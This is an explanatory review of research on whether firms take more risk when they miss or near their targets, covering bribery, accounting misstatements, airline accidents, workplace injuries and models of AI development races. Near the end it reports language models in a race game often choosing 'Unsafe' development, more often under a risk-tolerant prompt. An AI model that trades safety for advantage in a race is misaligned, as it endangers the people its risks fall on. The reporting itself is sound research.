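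R&D intensity can also rise without any new risk. If a firm keeps spending $10 million on research while its sales fall from $200 million to $160 million, its R&D intensity rises from 5% to 6.25%, even with no new projects. Some firms that seemed to search harder after a bad year may only have had lower sales.

### Bribery among Chinese firms

Xu, Zhou and Du (2019), in *Deviant Versus Aspirational Risk Taking*, examined research spending and bribery in the same firms. They argued that managers who fall short of a target are under strain and want a quick solution, so they take deviant risks, meaning illegal or unethical ones. In their view, managers who have exceeded their target are freer to think about the long run, so they spend more on research.

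Xu and colleagues studied 2,224 companies listed on the Shanghai and Shenzhen stock exchanges between 2007 and 2013, a total of 9,633 firm-years. Firms don't report their bribes, so they looked at entertainment and travel expenses, an account that Chinese managers also use to reimburse bribes with fake or inflated receipts. They estimated each firm's normal spending from its sales, assets, marketing costs, capital intensity and executive pay, and used any spending above that as their measure of bribery.

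They then estimated separate slopes above and below each aspiration level, using return on assets:

| Outcome | Comparison | Slope below | Slope above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal entertainment spending | Industry average | −0.73 | 0.11 (not significant) |
| Abnormal entertainment spending | Firm's own past | −0.38 | 0.05 (not significant) |
| R&D intensity | Industry average | 0.10 (not significant) | 1.10 |
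| R&D intensity | Firm's own past | −0.06 (not significant) | 0.12 (p < 0.10) |

When firms were below their aspiration level, abnormal entertainment spending rose with the shortfall, but R&D intensity did not change with it. Above the aspiration level, R&D intensity rose with performance, while entertainment spending did not.

Xu and colleagues report that the bribery measure falls by 24.8% when a firm's performance improves from two standard deviations below the mean to one. This percentage is hard to interpret because the measure averages close to zero. Performance below the industry average has a standard deviation of 6 percentage points. The slope of 0.73 implies that a firm 6 points further below the average has abnormal spending that is 0.044 higher (0.73 × 0.06), or about 7% of that measure's standard deviation.

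The response depended heavily on where the firm was. Xu and colleagues used an index of legal development in each province, which covers the supply of lawyers and accountants, the legal environment for business and the protection of intellectual property. They also measured competition by how evenly firms divided an industry's sales. Their full model gives:

slope below the industry average = −1.64 + 0.14 × legal development − 1.54 × competition

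In an industry with average competition, the slope is about −1.0 in a province one standard deviation below the average for legal development. It reaches zero where the legal development index is about 11; the average is 8.7. When Xu and colleagues split the sample, they found no significant relationship between the shortfall and the bribery measure in provinces with stronger legal institutions or in less competitive industries. In more competitive industries, the measure rose as firms fell further behind.

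Xu and colleagues suggest that where courts work well, even desperate managers find that bribery doesn't help, and that stronger competition puts more strain on firms already behind. But competition also strengthened the link between good performance and research, so it seems to push weak and strong firms in different directions.

The study's weakness is its measure of bribery. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot clearly separate bribes from ordinary lobbying or relationship-building. A firm that is losing customers has a legitimate reason to spend more on entertaining them. Its entertainment budget might also adjust slowly when sales drop, which would make it look abnormally high. Firms can also change what they disclose. China Railway Construction reported 0.8 billion yuan of these expenses in 2013 and none in 2014, after the government began an anti-corruption campaign, which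 is why the study stops in 2013.

The contrast between honest and dishonest firms is also less sharp than the theory implies. Xu and colleagues found that firms with higher R&D intensity had lower abnormal spending after controlling for other factors, but the raw correlation was only −0.02. A firm's research spending alone is therefore almost useless for predicting whether it pays bribes.

Even so, the results suggest that small firms that look cautious in studies of investment may be taking risks elsewhere. The response to a shortfall was stronger among smaller companies, privately controlled ones, and those with younger or newer chief executives. Small shipbuilders cut investment when they fell short, which researchers classified as caution. But a small firm could cancel a new factory and start paying bribes in the same year, and a study of its investment would pick up only the cancellation.

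### False accounts

Another quick way to reach a target is to change the reported result. Harris and Bromiley (2005), in *Financial Misrepresentation, Executive Compensation, and Firm Performance*, took 435 companies from a US government list of those that had corrected their accounts because of "irregularities" between January 1997 and June 2002. They matched each one with another company of similar size in the same industry, and compared how the companies had performed in the year before.

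Companies whose return on assets was far below their industry's average were much more likely to have misstated their accounts. Each additional 10 percentage points below the average raised the odds by about 68% (a slope of −5.17). Harris and Bromiley estimated that the probability of a misstatement over five years was more than 40% for a company 50 points below. Few companies are that far behind, and the probability began to rise quickly only when a company was more than 20 points below.

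How far a company fell below its own past performance had no significant effect, but whether it fell below at all did. The five-year probability dropped from 8.8% for companies just below last year's performance to 5.9% for those just above it. This suggests that some managers change the accounts to turn a small decline into a small improvement, a pattern that the usual straight slopes would miss.

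According to UVA Today, the final version of the study, *Incentives to Cheat* (Harris and Bromiley, 2007), also identified performance below the industry average as one of two main predictors of misstatements. The other was the share of the chief executive's pay that came from stock options. In the 2005 version, the probability of a misstatement more than doubled as that share rose from zero to 100%. A company's shortfall may therefore matter partly because it affects the chief executive personally, as Kacperczyk and colleagues argued about fund managers.

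Not every correction is evidence of fraud. Claims Journal (2007) reports that the researchers connected only about one in ten of the corrections to fraud or illegal practices, and the government's definition of an irregularity included material errors. A struggling company might make more errors because it has cut its accounting staff. Auditors and lawyers may also examine it more closely and find misstatements that would go unnoticed at other companies.

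### Firms that break rules while doing well

Xu and colleagues found no sign that bribery increases when firms perform above their aspiration level, but other studies have found more wrongdoing among successful firms. In *Why "good" firms do bad things*, Mishina, Dykes and colleagues (2010) studied large US manufacturers and found that exceeding either the firm's internal aspirations or outsiders' expectations made illegal activity more likely. Exceeding outsiders' expectations had a stronger effect in prominent firms. The sample covered 194 companies between 1990 and 1999, according to a university announcement that Elfenbein (2009) reposted.

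In that announcement, the lead researcher, Yuri Mishina, explained that most high performers can't sustain their results, and that investors punish prominent firms most severely when they disappoint. Managers then choose between certain punishment for missing the next target and the chance of getting away with cutting corners. Prospect theory describes the same choice between a certain loss and a gamble, except that here the loss has not happened yet.

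Harris and Bromiley also found that a company whose return on assets was 40 percentage points above the previous year's had a probability of misstatement of over 35% in the following five years. They suspect that a lucky year quickly raises the company's target, so that a return to normal results counts as a shortfall. If so, researchers would classify the company as successful when its managers have most reason to fear the next result.

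Mishina and colleagues also considered hubris, successful managers' belief that they can get away with what others cannot. In *Deviations from aspirational target levels and environmental and safety performance*, Wiengarten, Fan and colleagues tried to distinguish hubris from fear of a future loss. They compared 187 cases in which British courts had convicted a private manufacturer of breaking safety or environmental law with 187 similar firms not convicted that year. They reasoned that a firm fearing a loss would use its slack before it broke the law, while an overconfident firm would break the law regardless.

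One study found that convictions became more likely as firms' performance moved further from the aspiration level in either direction. Above that level, slack (spare resources) reduced the probability of a conviction in only one of six tests, so the researchers favored hubris as the explanation. Below it, spare inventory seemed to make convictions less likely and spare production capacity more likely.

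These results are less solid than they look. Of the convicted firms, 65 were above both aspiration levels and 55 were below both, similar to the 65 and 48 among the matched firms. The raw correlations between a conviction and the four performance measures ranged from −0.09 to 0.01. The steep slopes appeared only after Wiengarten and colleagues added many controls, including a statistical correction calculated partly from the firm's own profitability.

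Convictions are also a narrow measure of unsafe behavior. In 2017/18, British employers reported 70,062 accidents to the safety regulator, which issued 11,522 enforcement notices, but courts convicted only 493 firms. Airlines provide better data because they can't easily hide a crash.

### Accidents at less profitable airlines

Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, studied 35 large US passenger airlines from 1957 to 1986. She counted accidents that killed or seriously injured someone or substantially damaged an aircraft, and modeled them as:

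expected accidents = departures × e^(b × operating margin + other factors)

The operating margin is profit before interest and taxes as a share of revenue. Rose used the previous year's figure so that the cost of an accident could not affect it. The other factors included the airline's average flight length, its experience, and the share of its flights that were international.

With all airlines together, b was −0.969, which means that a one-standard-deviation increase in the margin (7.6 percentage points) reduces accidents by about 7%. At the average rate for the early 1980s, that would be a drop from 3.42 to 3.17 accidents per million departures. The estimate was only borderline significant, but it became larger and more precise when Rose compared each airline with its own long-run average. Bad managers who fail at both profit and safety are therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation.

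The link seemed strongest among smaller airlines. In the version that compared each airline with its own average, b was −2.78 for small airlines, −1.80 for medium-sized ones and −0.69 for large ones. These figures imply that a 10-point drop in margin goes with about 32% more accidents at a small airline, 20% more at a medium-sized one and 7% more at a large one, though the estimate for large airlines was not distinguishable from zero. Accidents are so rare that Rose could not rule out equal effects in all three groups.

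She therefore repeated the analysis with incidents, which are hazardous events that don't end in an accident. Using data on 26 airlines from 1981 to 1986, she could reject the hypothesis that profitability had the same effect at airlines of all sizes. A one-percentage-point increase in margin reduced reported incidents by 4 to 8% at small airlines and by 2 to 3% at medium-sized ones. At large airlines, reported incidents rose with profitability. But airlines have some discretion over what they report, and a more careful airline may report more incidents.

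Rose suggested several possible reasons, including that an unprofitable airline may be unable to pay for maintenance and training, or that its owners may have little left to lose if a crash bankrupts it. She could not distinguish between these explanations, and only the second involves a willingness to gamble. Other research is also mixed. *Safety, profitability and the load factor for airlines in the USA* found no effect of profitability on accidents when it tested profitability alone, but some evidence of an effect when it also considered growth in the share of seats filled.

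### The most accidents close to the target

Peter Madsen, a management professor at Brigham Young University, thought the earlier results were inconsistent because researchers had looked for a straight-line relationship between profitability and accidents. BYU News' *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines' profitability and their accident rates* reports that his study covered 133 US airlines and 915 accidents from 1990 to 2007. Accidents were most likely when an airline's performance was very close to its profit target, which he based on its recent performance. For every 10% that performance deviated from the target in either direction, an accident became 7% less likely. The pattern also appeared in 5,829 less serious incidents.

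When an airline is just short of its target, a small saving can decide whether it gets there. Madsen doubts that managers consciously cut safety spending to reach the target, but he thinks people unknowingly take risks to achieve a goal. A small saving would make no difference to an airline far from its target, and The Daily Universe's *BYU study finds link between airline profitability and risk* (2012) quotes him as saying that the pressure is weaker there. He also described the effects as "statistically meaningful, but still very small".

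In Madsen's study, airlines far below their targets had fewer accidents than airlines that had almost reached theirs, which contradicts the simple prediction that risk grows with the shortfall. The result also doesn't show that struggling airlines became rigid, since an airline can have few accidents because it follows its safety routines closely or because it has invested in better ones.

### Struggling airlines that replaced more aircraft

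Gaba and Greve (2019), in *Safe or Profitable?*, asked what airlines do when their safety falls below their aspiration level. Replacing an aircraft type that has a poor safety record is expensive, because the airline sells the old aircraft at a discount and buys the replacements at a premium. Gaba and Greve combined data on airline fleets worldwide with records of accidents that left an aircraft permanently unfit to fly.

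INSEAD Knowledge's *How Airlines Manage Conflicts Between Profits and Safety* reports that, among airlines with better-than-average safety records, the less profitable ones increased their sales of aircraft by 55% after such an accident, and the more profitable ones by 29%. Among airlines with worse-than-average records, the less profitable ones were 50% more likely to sell than the more profitable ones. Less profitable airlines also sold more when media coverage of their aircraft was most negative.

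Gaba and Greve argue that when a firm falls short on several conflicting goals at once, its managers start to worry about failure and give priority to the goal they consider most important for survival. An airline that is losing money is less likely than a profitable one to survive another crash, so its managers pay for safer aircraft even though they are less able to afford them.

A need for cash could explain part of the result more simply. Kuusela and colleagues found that companies sold more businesses as they fell further below their aspiration levels. A struggling airline might have wanted to sell some aircraft anyway and chosen the type that had just crashed. But a need for cash would not explain why an airline would go on to buy more reliable replacements, as Gaba and Greve describe.

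### Can the airline studies be reconciled?

Rose's findings are fairly easy to reconcile with Gaba and Greve's, because Rose measured how often accidents happen, while Gaba and Greve measured what airlines do after one. An unprofitable airline could let training and maintenance slip in many small ways for years, then replace its aircraft after a crash. Different people also make these decisions. Gaba and Greve note that top executives decide which aircraft to buy and know what an accident could do to the firm. These executives might even buy safer aircraft because they suspect that cost-cutting elsewhere has made the airline less safe.

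Rose and Madsen agree about airlines above their targets, where accidents become rarer as profits rise. They disagree about those below. Part of the disagreement could be due to Rose's straight line. Suppose that accidents follow Madsen's pattern and a researcher observes four airlines:

| Performance relative to target | Accident rate (at target = 100) |
|---|---|
| 10% below | 93 |
| At target | 100 |
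| 10% above | 93 |
| 20% above | 86 |

A straight line through these points slopes downward, so the researcher would conclude that less profitable airlines have more accidents. The airline below its target is safer than the one that has reached it, but too few airlines are below target to change the slope.

This can't easily explain Rose's results for small airlines. In her data on incidents, small airlines had a slightly negative average operating margin, and the link between low profits and incidents was stronger for them than for any other group. If airlines in serious financial trouble are safer, that link should have been weaker for small airlines. But an airline that loses money every year may be close to its own past performance, and Madsen would count it as near its target. The two studies also cover different periods, and the US government regulated fares and routes for most of the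 years Rose studied.

Gaba and Greve's rule could also reconcile these findings. When an airline is near its target, managers aren't worried about survival, so they concentrate on profit and let safety slip. When it is far below, they see a crash as a threat to the airline's survival and protect safety. This fits both Madsen's pattern and the aircraft sales, and it resembles March and Shapira's idea that attention shifts to the survival point as performance worsens.

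But the rule then predicts that small, unprofitable airlines will be especially careful, and Rose found the opposite. They may have wanted to be careful but couldn't afford enough mechanics. This assumption makes all three results consistent, but none of the studies tested it. To apply the rule, researchers must also know in advance which goal managers consider more important for survival. An airline that can't pay its staff next month may reasonably decide that cash matters more than preventing an accident that will probably never happen.

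A better test would follow maintenance, training and cash reserves at the same airlines over time. If only the struggling airlines without cash cut maintenance, a lack of money is the likelier cause of the accidents Rose studied. If those with cash cut it too, managers probably put profit first. For now, the evidence for the rule is strongest for large decisions that top executives make after an accident, and much weaker for everyday safety.

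### Injuries at firms that barely meet their forecasts

Research on workplace injuries supports Madsen's view that the greatest danger is close to the target. In *Earnings expectations and employee safety*, Caskey and Ozel (2017) compared injury rates at US firms that met or just beat analysts' earnings forecasts with those at firms that missed them or beat them comfortably. The sample had 35,350 annual observations of individual workplaces at 868 firms, according to MEC&F Expert Engineers' *Workplace Injuries Are More Common When Companies Face Earnings Pressure* (2017).

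Rates of injury and illness were 5 to 15% higher in periods when a firm met or just beat its forecast. OHS Insider's *New study finds efforts meet financial benchmarks may undermine safety* reports that about one worker in 24 was injured at these firms, compared with one in 27 at other firms. In a workforce of 10,000, that would be about 46 more injuries a year.

Caskey and Ozel connected the higher injury rates to heavier workloads and unusual cuts in discretionary spending, which includes safety training and maintenance. A manager who needs another cent per share before the quarter ends can ask for overtime and postpone a training course. Both help earnings immediately, while the risk of injury falls on other people.

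However, these results differ from Madsen's in one respect. Caskey and Ozel found fewer injuries among firms that missed their forecasts than among those that just met them, although the first group also included firms that had missed by a lot. If being close to the target were enough to cause injuries, firms that just missed should have had as many as those that just met it. Some firms may have reached their forecasts *because* they had cut corners, while similar firms fell short because they had not. In that case, the danger comes from what managers do to reach the target. These firms would appear in the data as having met their targets, so a study that looked for risk-taking only below the aspiration level would miss the corner-cutting.

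Analysts seem to have a second effect, because they watch firms as well as set targets for them. *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?* found lower injury rates at firms that more analysts followed, especially those with weak internal governance and few unionized workers. Gentry and Shen had found a similar pattern in research spending. After a missed forecast, firms with average coverage, about eight analysts, cut R&D, but most of this effect disappeared at firms with about 16. Both results suggest that managers are less willing to sacrifice safety or research when outsiders would notice, although firms with more coverage might simply be better run.

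### What makes airlines special

Airline accidents involve deaths, serious injuries or substantial damage, so, as Rose points out, they are likely to be reported accurately. A manufacturer's customers, by comparison, would rarely hear about an injured worker.

Regulators can also ground an airline's aircraft, as they did with the Boeing 737 MAX after two fatal crashes. Rose thought closer supervision by the US aviation regulator might be one reason profits had less effect on safety at the largest airlines. Passengers, insurers and pilots all have reasons to punish an airline that neglects safety. Passengers can book with a competitor, insurers can raise its premiums, and pilots are themselves on board.

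Under these conditions, it makes sense for executives to treat safety as necessary for survival. Gaba and Greve's rule could lead to the opposite decision in an industry where harm takes years to appear, falls on people who aren't customers or is hard to trace to one firm. Executives there might see missing a profit target as the greater threat to the firm and cut safety first.

Madsen expects the same pattern in other dangerous industries, such as nuclear power and mining, although he did not examine data from them. He considers airlines a conservative test because they are already so safe and closely regulated. If he is right, the pressure to cut corners near a target could do more damage in those industries, and fewer outsiders would be able to see it.

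## Do competitors who trail in a race gamble more, and does that need a psychological explanation?

An airline can usually reach its profit target even if other airlines do well too. In a race, a competitor succeeds only by finishing ahead of somebody else, and second place may be worth very little. A trailing competitor can therefore have a good reason to gamble even if its managers are calm, well informed and untroubled by losses.

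### When only winning pays

Suppose a firm is 10 points behind the leader with one round left, and only the winner gets a prize. The firm can gain 5 points for certain, or it can take a gamble with a 30% chance of gaining 20 points and a 70% chance of losing 10. The gamble loses 1 point on average (0.3 × 20 − 0.7 × 10 = −1), so a firm that wanted as many points as possible would take the certain gain. But the certain gain leaves it 5 points behind if the leader gains nothing, and 10 points behind if the leader also gains 5. If the gamble succeeds, the firm wins in both cases. The firm does better to gamble, because that gives it a 30% chance of the prize instead of none, and losing by 20 points is no worse than losing by 5.

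Few real races pay only the winner. Suppose each point is worth $1 million to the firm whether or not it wins. The gamble then earns $6 million less on average than the certain gain, but adds a 30% chance of winning the prize. The firm should gamble if the prize is worth more than $20 million (6 / 0.3) and take the certain gain if it is worth less.

The size of the gap also matters. If the leader makes no further gains, a firm 4 points behind can win by taking the certain gain, so it doesn't need to gamble. A firm 25 points behind can't win either way, so the prize gives it no reason to gamble. Only firms in between have to take the risk to win. Lopes's theory predicts a similar pattern when people aim for a target, since a person who can't reach the target with either option has no reason to give up security to pursue it.

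This calculation involves no fear and no reference point. Prospect theory would also predict the gamble if managers saw anything short of victory as a loss, so we can't tell from the gamble alone which explanation is right.

### Models of leaders and laggards

Cabral's *R&D Competition When Firms Choose Variance* (2003) models a race with no fixed end, in which each firm chooses between a technology whose progress varies little and one whose progress varies a lot. Under some conditions, the leader chooses the safe technology and the laggard chooses the risky one, which matches the intuition from sports that the laggard has nothing to lose.

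The result can also hold when there is no single prize. *Go for broke or play it safe?* (Anderson and Cabral, 2007) models two players who each earn a continuous flow of payoffs that rises with their lead, within upper and lower limits. Their choices affect how much the lead varies but not its average change. Patient players play safe when they are far enough ahead and take risks when they are far enough behind.

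Trailing firms have more reason to gamble than leaders because market share can't fall below 0% or rise above 100%. A firm with a tiny share therefore has little left to lose, and a dominant firm has little left to gain. Suppose a firm's market share is 2% when it is 20 points behind its rival, 10% when it is 10 points behind, 50% when they are level, 90% when it is 10 points ahead and 98% when it is 20 points ahead. If the firm is 10 points behind, taking an even chance of moving 10 points up or down raises its average market share from 10% to 26%. If it is 10 points ahead, the same gamble lowers its average share from 90% to 74%.

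Liu (2023), in *Hail Mary Pass*, added the option of giving up. (The title refers to a desperate long throw at the end of an American football game.) Two competitors pay a running cost for as long as they stay in the contest, and only the one currently ahead can win the prize, which it does at a random moment. Each competitor's progress k follows:

dk = (1 + aπ) dt + aσ dw

The competitor chooses a = 0 for the safe method, which advances it at a steady speed of 1, or a = 1 for the risky one. π is the risky method's average speed minus the safe method's, so if π is −0.5, the risky method is on average half as fast. σ is the size of the random swings, and dw is the random movement.

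The follower still chooses the risky method, however slow it is, because if both competitors used the safe method, the gap would never close and the follower would pay its costs for nothing. It drops out once the gap passes a certain size, which is larger when the prize is large compared with the running cost and smaller when the risky method is very slow. If the risky method became useless, even a slight gap would make the follower quit at once.

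Liu also found that the leader gambles when the follower is close to giving up, if the risky method is somewhat faster on average but not by enough to justify the risk on its own. A lucky advance would end the contest, and the leader is far enough ahead to survive a bad result.

A firm that takes more risk does not necessarily invest more. In the model in *Dynamic Patent Races with Risky Choices*, the leader invests more than the follower, but the follower is more likely to choose the riskier path to an innovation. A researcher who measured risk-taking by R&D spending alone would therefore wrongly conclude that the leader takes more risk.

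In all of these models, competitors know how far behind they are and what their options are likely to yield, but managers in a new industry often know neither.

### Disk drives, weightlifters and racing drivers

In *An Empirical Exploration of a Technology Race* (1997), Josh Lerner found that disk drive manufacturers trailing the leader in storage density were more likely to innovate than the leader. This fits the idea that laggards try harder, but it is weak evidence that they gamble. When a leader launches a better drive, some of the sales come from its own older product, while a follower takes nearly all of its sales from other firms. The follower therefore has more to gain from the same improvement, even if it involves no unusual risk.

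Sport provides better measures of risk. Weightlifters must announce the weight they will try before each attempt, and a failed lift scores nothing. Genakos and Pagliero (2012), in *Interim Rank, Risk Taking, and Performance in Dynamic Tournaments*, could therefore measure the risk lifters chose separately from how well they performed. Lifters just behind the leaders took the most risk, while the leaders and those far down the ranking took less, much as we would expect from the example with the 30% gamble.

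However, the lifters performed worse than expected when they were ranked near the top, although they had more to gain from a successful lift. The incentive to win can explain which weights they chose but not why they failed to lift them, and pressure seems a likelier reason for those failures.

*Competitive Crowding and Risk Taking in a Tournament* (Bothner, Kang and Stuart, 2007) found that drivers in NASCAR, the main US stock-car racing series, crash more often when rivals close in on them from behind in the standings. The models predict this result less easily. These drivers are taking risks to defend a position and may not be trying to catch anybody.

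There is a rational explanation for this too. If a driver must go faster to keep a valuable place, the added risk of a crash may be worth taking. But a driver who treats his current place as a reference point would also race harder to keep it than to gain the next one. We can't tell from crashes which motive a driver had, and some crashes are due to bad luck or another driver's mistake. Still, the finding shows that a study of competitive risk-taking should include leaders whose advantage is shrinking as well as competitors who are already behind.

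### When the gamble endangers everyone

A weightlifter who attempts too much harms only his own chances, but some technologies could harm all the competitors if one of them deploys too early. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a 2022 working paper, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe modeled a race between two states that can deploy a technology before they have learned how to minimize its risks. Whether the laggard deploys early depends on how capable it is and how hostile the states are to each other.

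A simplified example, not the paper's own, shows why both matter. Suppose a disaster would cost the laggard 100 and a victory for its rival would cost it L, which is larger when the two are more hostile. If the laggard waits, its rival wins. If it deploys now, it has a 40% chance of winning, a 20% chance of causing a disaster and a 40% chance of losing anyway:

expected cost of waiting = L

expected cost of deploying = 0.2 × 100 + 0.4 × L

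The laggard deploys if L, the harm it suffers from losing the race, is more than about 33. If L is 20, it would rather lose the race than risk a disaster. If L is 60, it deploys, because the expected harm from deploying is 44, which is less than the 60 from losing. If the laggard were much less capable, with only a 5% chance of winning and the same 20% chance of a disaster, it would deploy only if L were more than 80, so at 60 it would wait.

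Stafford, Trager and Dafoe found the same pattern. If hostility is moderate or the laggard is not very capable, the laggard doesn't use the risky technology unless it catches up, so a close race is more dangerous. If hostility is high and the laggard is nearly as capable as the leader, the laggard gambles while it is behind, and the shared risk falls if it catches up. Helping a laggard catch up could therefore make a race safer or more dangerous.

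They also found that safety improvements can backfire. Suppose L is 30 in the example, so the capable laggard waits. Researchers then halve the chance of a disaster to 10%, which leaves a 50% chance of losing. Deploying now has an expected cost of 0.1 × 100 + 0.5 × 30 = 25, so the laggard deploys. The chance that the laggard causes a disaster has risen from zero to 10%, even though the technology is safer.

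The model's most dangerous case depends on the assumption that losing the race is almost as bad as a disaster, which is easier to defend for enemy states than for firms. A state may see a hostile power's victory that way. A company that loses to a competitor loses sales and perhaps its independence, which its managers may consider far less bad than a disaster.

### An experiment on an idealized AI race

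*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an experiment on how people behave in such a race. Online participants played in pairs, each as a company developing a technology. In every round, each player chose between Safe development, which moved them forward 1 step, and Unsafe development, which moved them forward 1.5 steps. The race lasted at least five rounds, and each round from the fifth on had a 20% chance of being the last.

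Participants also earned money in each round:

| Player's choice | Rival chooses Safe | Rival chooses Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

The player with the most steps at the end won a prize of 100 units, worth £2, and tied players shared it. But a winner could suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. In the 60% group, for instance, a winner who had chosen Unsafe half the time had a 30% chance of losing the money.

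Fernández Domingos and Han had preregistered two main hypotheses. They expected participants to choose Unsafe less often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and expected participants' attitudes to risk, measured by a separate choice between six gambles, to predict how often they chose Unsafe. The data supported neither hypothesis. Among the 338 participants in the main analysis, the 60% group chose Unsafe 55.8% of the time and the 90% group 56.4%.

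The researchers added the 10% group later, and its members chose Unsafe 64.0% of the time. (One of the paper's figure captions reverses this difference.) The researchers recruited this group separately, and a much larger share of its members came from South Africa, which weakens the comparison. Once the analysis included nationality and other characteristics, the differences between the three groups were not statistically significant.

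After these results, Fernández Domingos and Han explored what else might predict the choices, using 2,888 decisions from the second round on. The clearest predictor was the rival's last move, with participants more likely to choose Unsafe if their rival had just done so (coefficient 0.607, p = 0.002). A player who would otherwise choose Unsafe half the time would choose it about 65% of the time after a rival's Unsafe move.

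The evidence about falling behind, which gave the paper its title, is much weaker. The coefficient for being one step further ahead was −0.296 (p = 0.048), which would lower a 50% probability of choosing Unsafe to about 43%. In a related model that left out the player's first-round choice, the coefficient was −0.238 and not significant (p = 0.113).

Both figures also apply only when the two players had just chosen Safe. Adding up the coefficients in the main model gives the effect of being one step further ahead in each situation:

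| Last round | Effect of being one step further ahead |
|---|---|
| Both chose Safe | −0.296 |
| Player chose Safe, rival chose Unsafe | −0.078 |
| Player chose Unsafe, rival chose Safe | 0.170 |
| Both chose Unsafe | 0.205 |

After players had chosen Unsafe themselves, they chose it more often when they were ahead. The estimated effect of position across all four situations combined was slightly positive and not significant (0.065). Participants chose Unsafe more than half the time, so the situation in which falling behind seems to matter is not the usual one. That finding is exploratory, with a p-value just below 0.05, and needs a new experiment to confirm it.

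The design also gives a calculating player a reason to respond to position. Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) point out in *Humans Are More Diverse* that a player who ends the race behind never faces the setback draw. Choosing Unsafe earns an extra 1.4 units in the round whatever the rival does, so a player who is sure to lose should always choose it and isn't gambling by doing so. For a player who is sure to win a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90%, each Unsafe choice adds 10 percentage points to the chance of a setback. That reduces the player's expected payoff by more than 10 units, in exchange for a gain of 1.4. The effect of position could therefore come from fear of falling behind or from players calculating their expected payoffs.

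But participants did not follow the arithmetic closely. Fernández Domingos and Han built an evolutionary model in which players copy strategies that earn more. When the maximum risk is 10%, the most successful strategy is to choose Unsafe every time. At 60%, it is to start with Unsafe and then copy the rival, and at 90%, to start with Safe and then copy the rival. According to Pham and colleagues, the model's main version predicts Unsafe choices 99%, 98% and 2% of the time at the three risk levels. Participants chose Unsafe 64%, 56% and 56% of the time. Fernández Domingos and Han got closer to these figures by assuming that players often switch strategy at random and respond only weakly to differences in earnings.

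Participants who responded to the rival's last move might have been retaliating, or they might have expected the rival to choose Unsafe again and leave them behind. Fernández Domingos and Han caution that their estimates don't isolate cause and effect, because each choice depends on everything that happened earlier in the race. A setback in their game harms only the winner, so the experiment can't show whether people would accept a danger to everyone to catch up.

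Pham and colleagues also had language models play the game, including versions with three to five players. When the prompt didn't describe the company's executive, OpenAI's GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe in 20% of decisions when it was leading and 33% when it was last. When the prompt described an executive with a high tolerance for risk, the pattern reversed, to 63% when leading and 50% when last. GPT-5.4-nano, another OpenAI model, chose Unsafe about 85% of the time in every position without such a description. These figures don't support a general rule that language models take more risk when they are behind.

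### Risk without a laggard

In several economic models from 2026, AI races can become dangerous without any firm being behind. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety as they try to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's. In the model, when the same total resources are spread over more firms, a larger share goes to speed and the risk of a catastrophe rises.

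A simpler model than theirs shows how this can happen. Suppose n identical firms have equal budgets. A firm's chance of arriving first is its share of all the money spent on speed, and the chance that its technology is safe is the share of its own budget that it spends on safety. It earns a prize only if it arrives first with a safe technology. When every firm makes its best choice given what the others do, each spends this share of its budget on speed:

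share spent on speed = (n − 1) / (2n − 1)

The share is 33% with two firms, 44% with five and 49% with twenty. A single firm would spend almost everything on safety, because it has no competitors to beat. The firms in this example are always tied, so the danger comes entirely from the number of firms.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also found that above a critical market size, firms race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them. In the model, this behavior follows from each firm's incentives, though a psychologist might see it as a sign of panic.

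The advantage of moving first can have a similar effect. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) considers two firms that can each release an AI system now or test it first. A firm that releases early gets a larger market share than one that enters later. Both firms may therefore release too early, even if waiting would increase their combined profits.

This is more likely when the two systems have similar flaws. Releasing early is most profitable if both systems are safe, because the first firm then keeps its advantage over a competitor that is still in the market. When the systems have similar flaws, if one is safe, the other is more likely to be safe too.

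In some cases, the model has one outcome in which both firms wait and another in which both release early because each expects the other to do so. Choi and colleagues attribute the second outcome to fear of missing out, but it doesn't require emotion, since releasing early can be the right choice for a firm that expects its competitor to do the same. They also found that competition can make firms wait too long, because each hopes to learn from the other's release.

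Firms can also race because they don't trust each other to stop. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that would both like to stop developing a dangerous technology but don't want to stop first. They may race until a disaster happens if each learns too slowly that the other has stopped, or if each suspects that the other will never stop. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) separates the pressure to race into discounting of the future, a shared danger whose harm falls partly on others, and competition for the prize.

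A second model by the same economists does include a laggard. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, assumed that safety research advances at a steady speed and that a disaster becomes possible when the more advanced firm gets ahead of it. Firms can slow down, pause and start again. In the simplest case, where the yearly risk of a disaster is constant once the leader has passed the safety threshold, two firms that are level at that threshold do better by keeping pace with safety research if:

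yearly risk of disaster > (1 − g) × (α − β)

Here g is the speed of safety research as a fraction of the firms' top speed, and α − β is the rate at which both firms' profits grow when both race. If profits would grow by 10% a year and safety research moves at half of top speed, the firms do better by holding back when the yearly risk is above 5%. When the risk is low, racing is the only equilibrium. At intermediate levels of risk, the firms may race or hold back, depending on what each expects the other to do.

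In the equilibrium with restraint, a firm that is behind always develops as fast as it can, while the leader eventually pauses. The trailing firm is not gambling, though its spending could look reckless to an outsider. Only the most advanced technology creates danger in this model, so the trailing firm adds no risk until it catches up with the leader.

### Telling a calculated gamble from a psychological one

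Rational gambling depends on what the competitors can win and whether they can still win it. Prospect theory and the behavioral theory of the firm start from an aspiration level, which managers may hold whether or not there is a prize. The two kinds of explanation therefore make different predictions when one condition changes and the others stay the same:

| Situation | If firms gamble only to win | If firms react to a missed target |
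|---|---|---|
| Second place pays almost as much as first | Laggards stop gambling | Laggards who aim for first place still gamble |
| The leader does worse than in its own past | It plays safe while its lead is secure | It searches for a solution and may take more risk |
| The gap becomes too large to close | Laggards stop gambling or leave | Prospect theory still predicts gambling |
| The end approaches and the gap stays the same | Laggards gamble more | The size of the shortfall gives no reason for a change |

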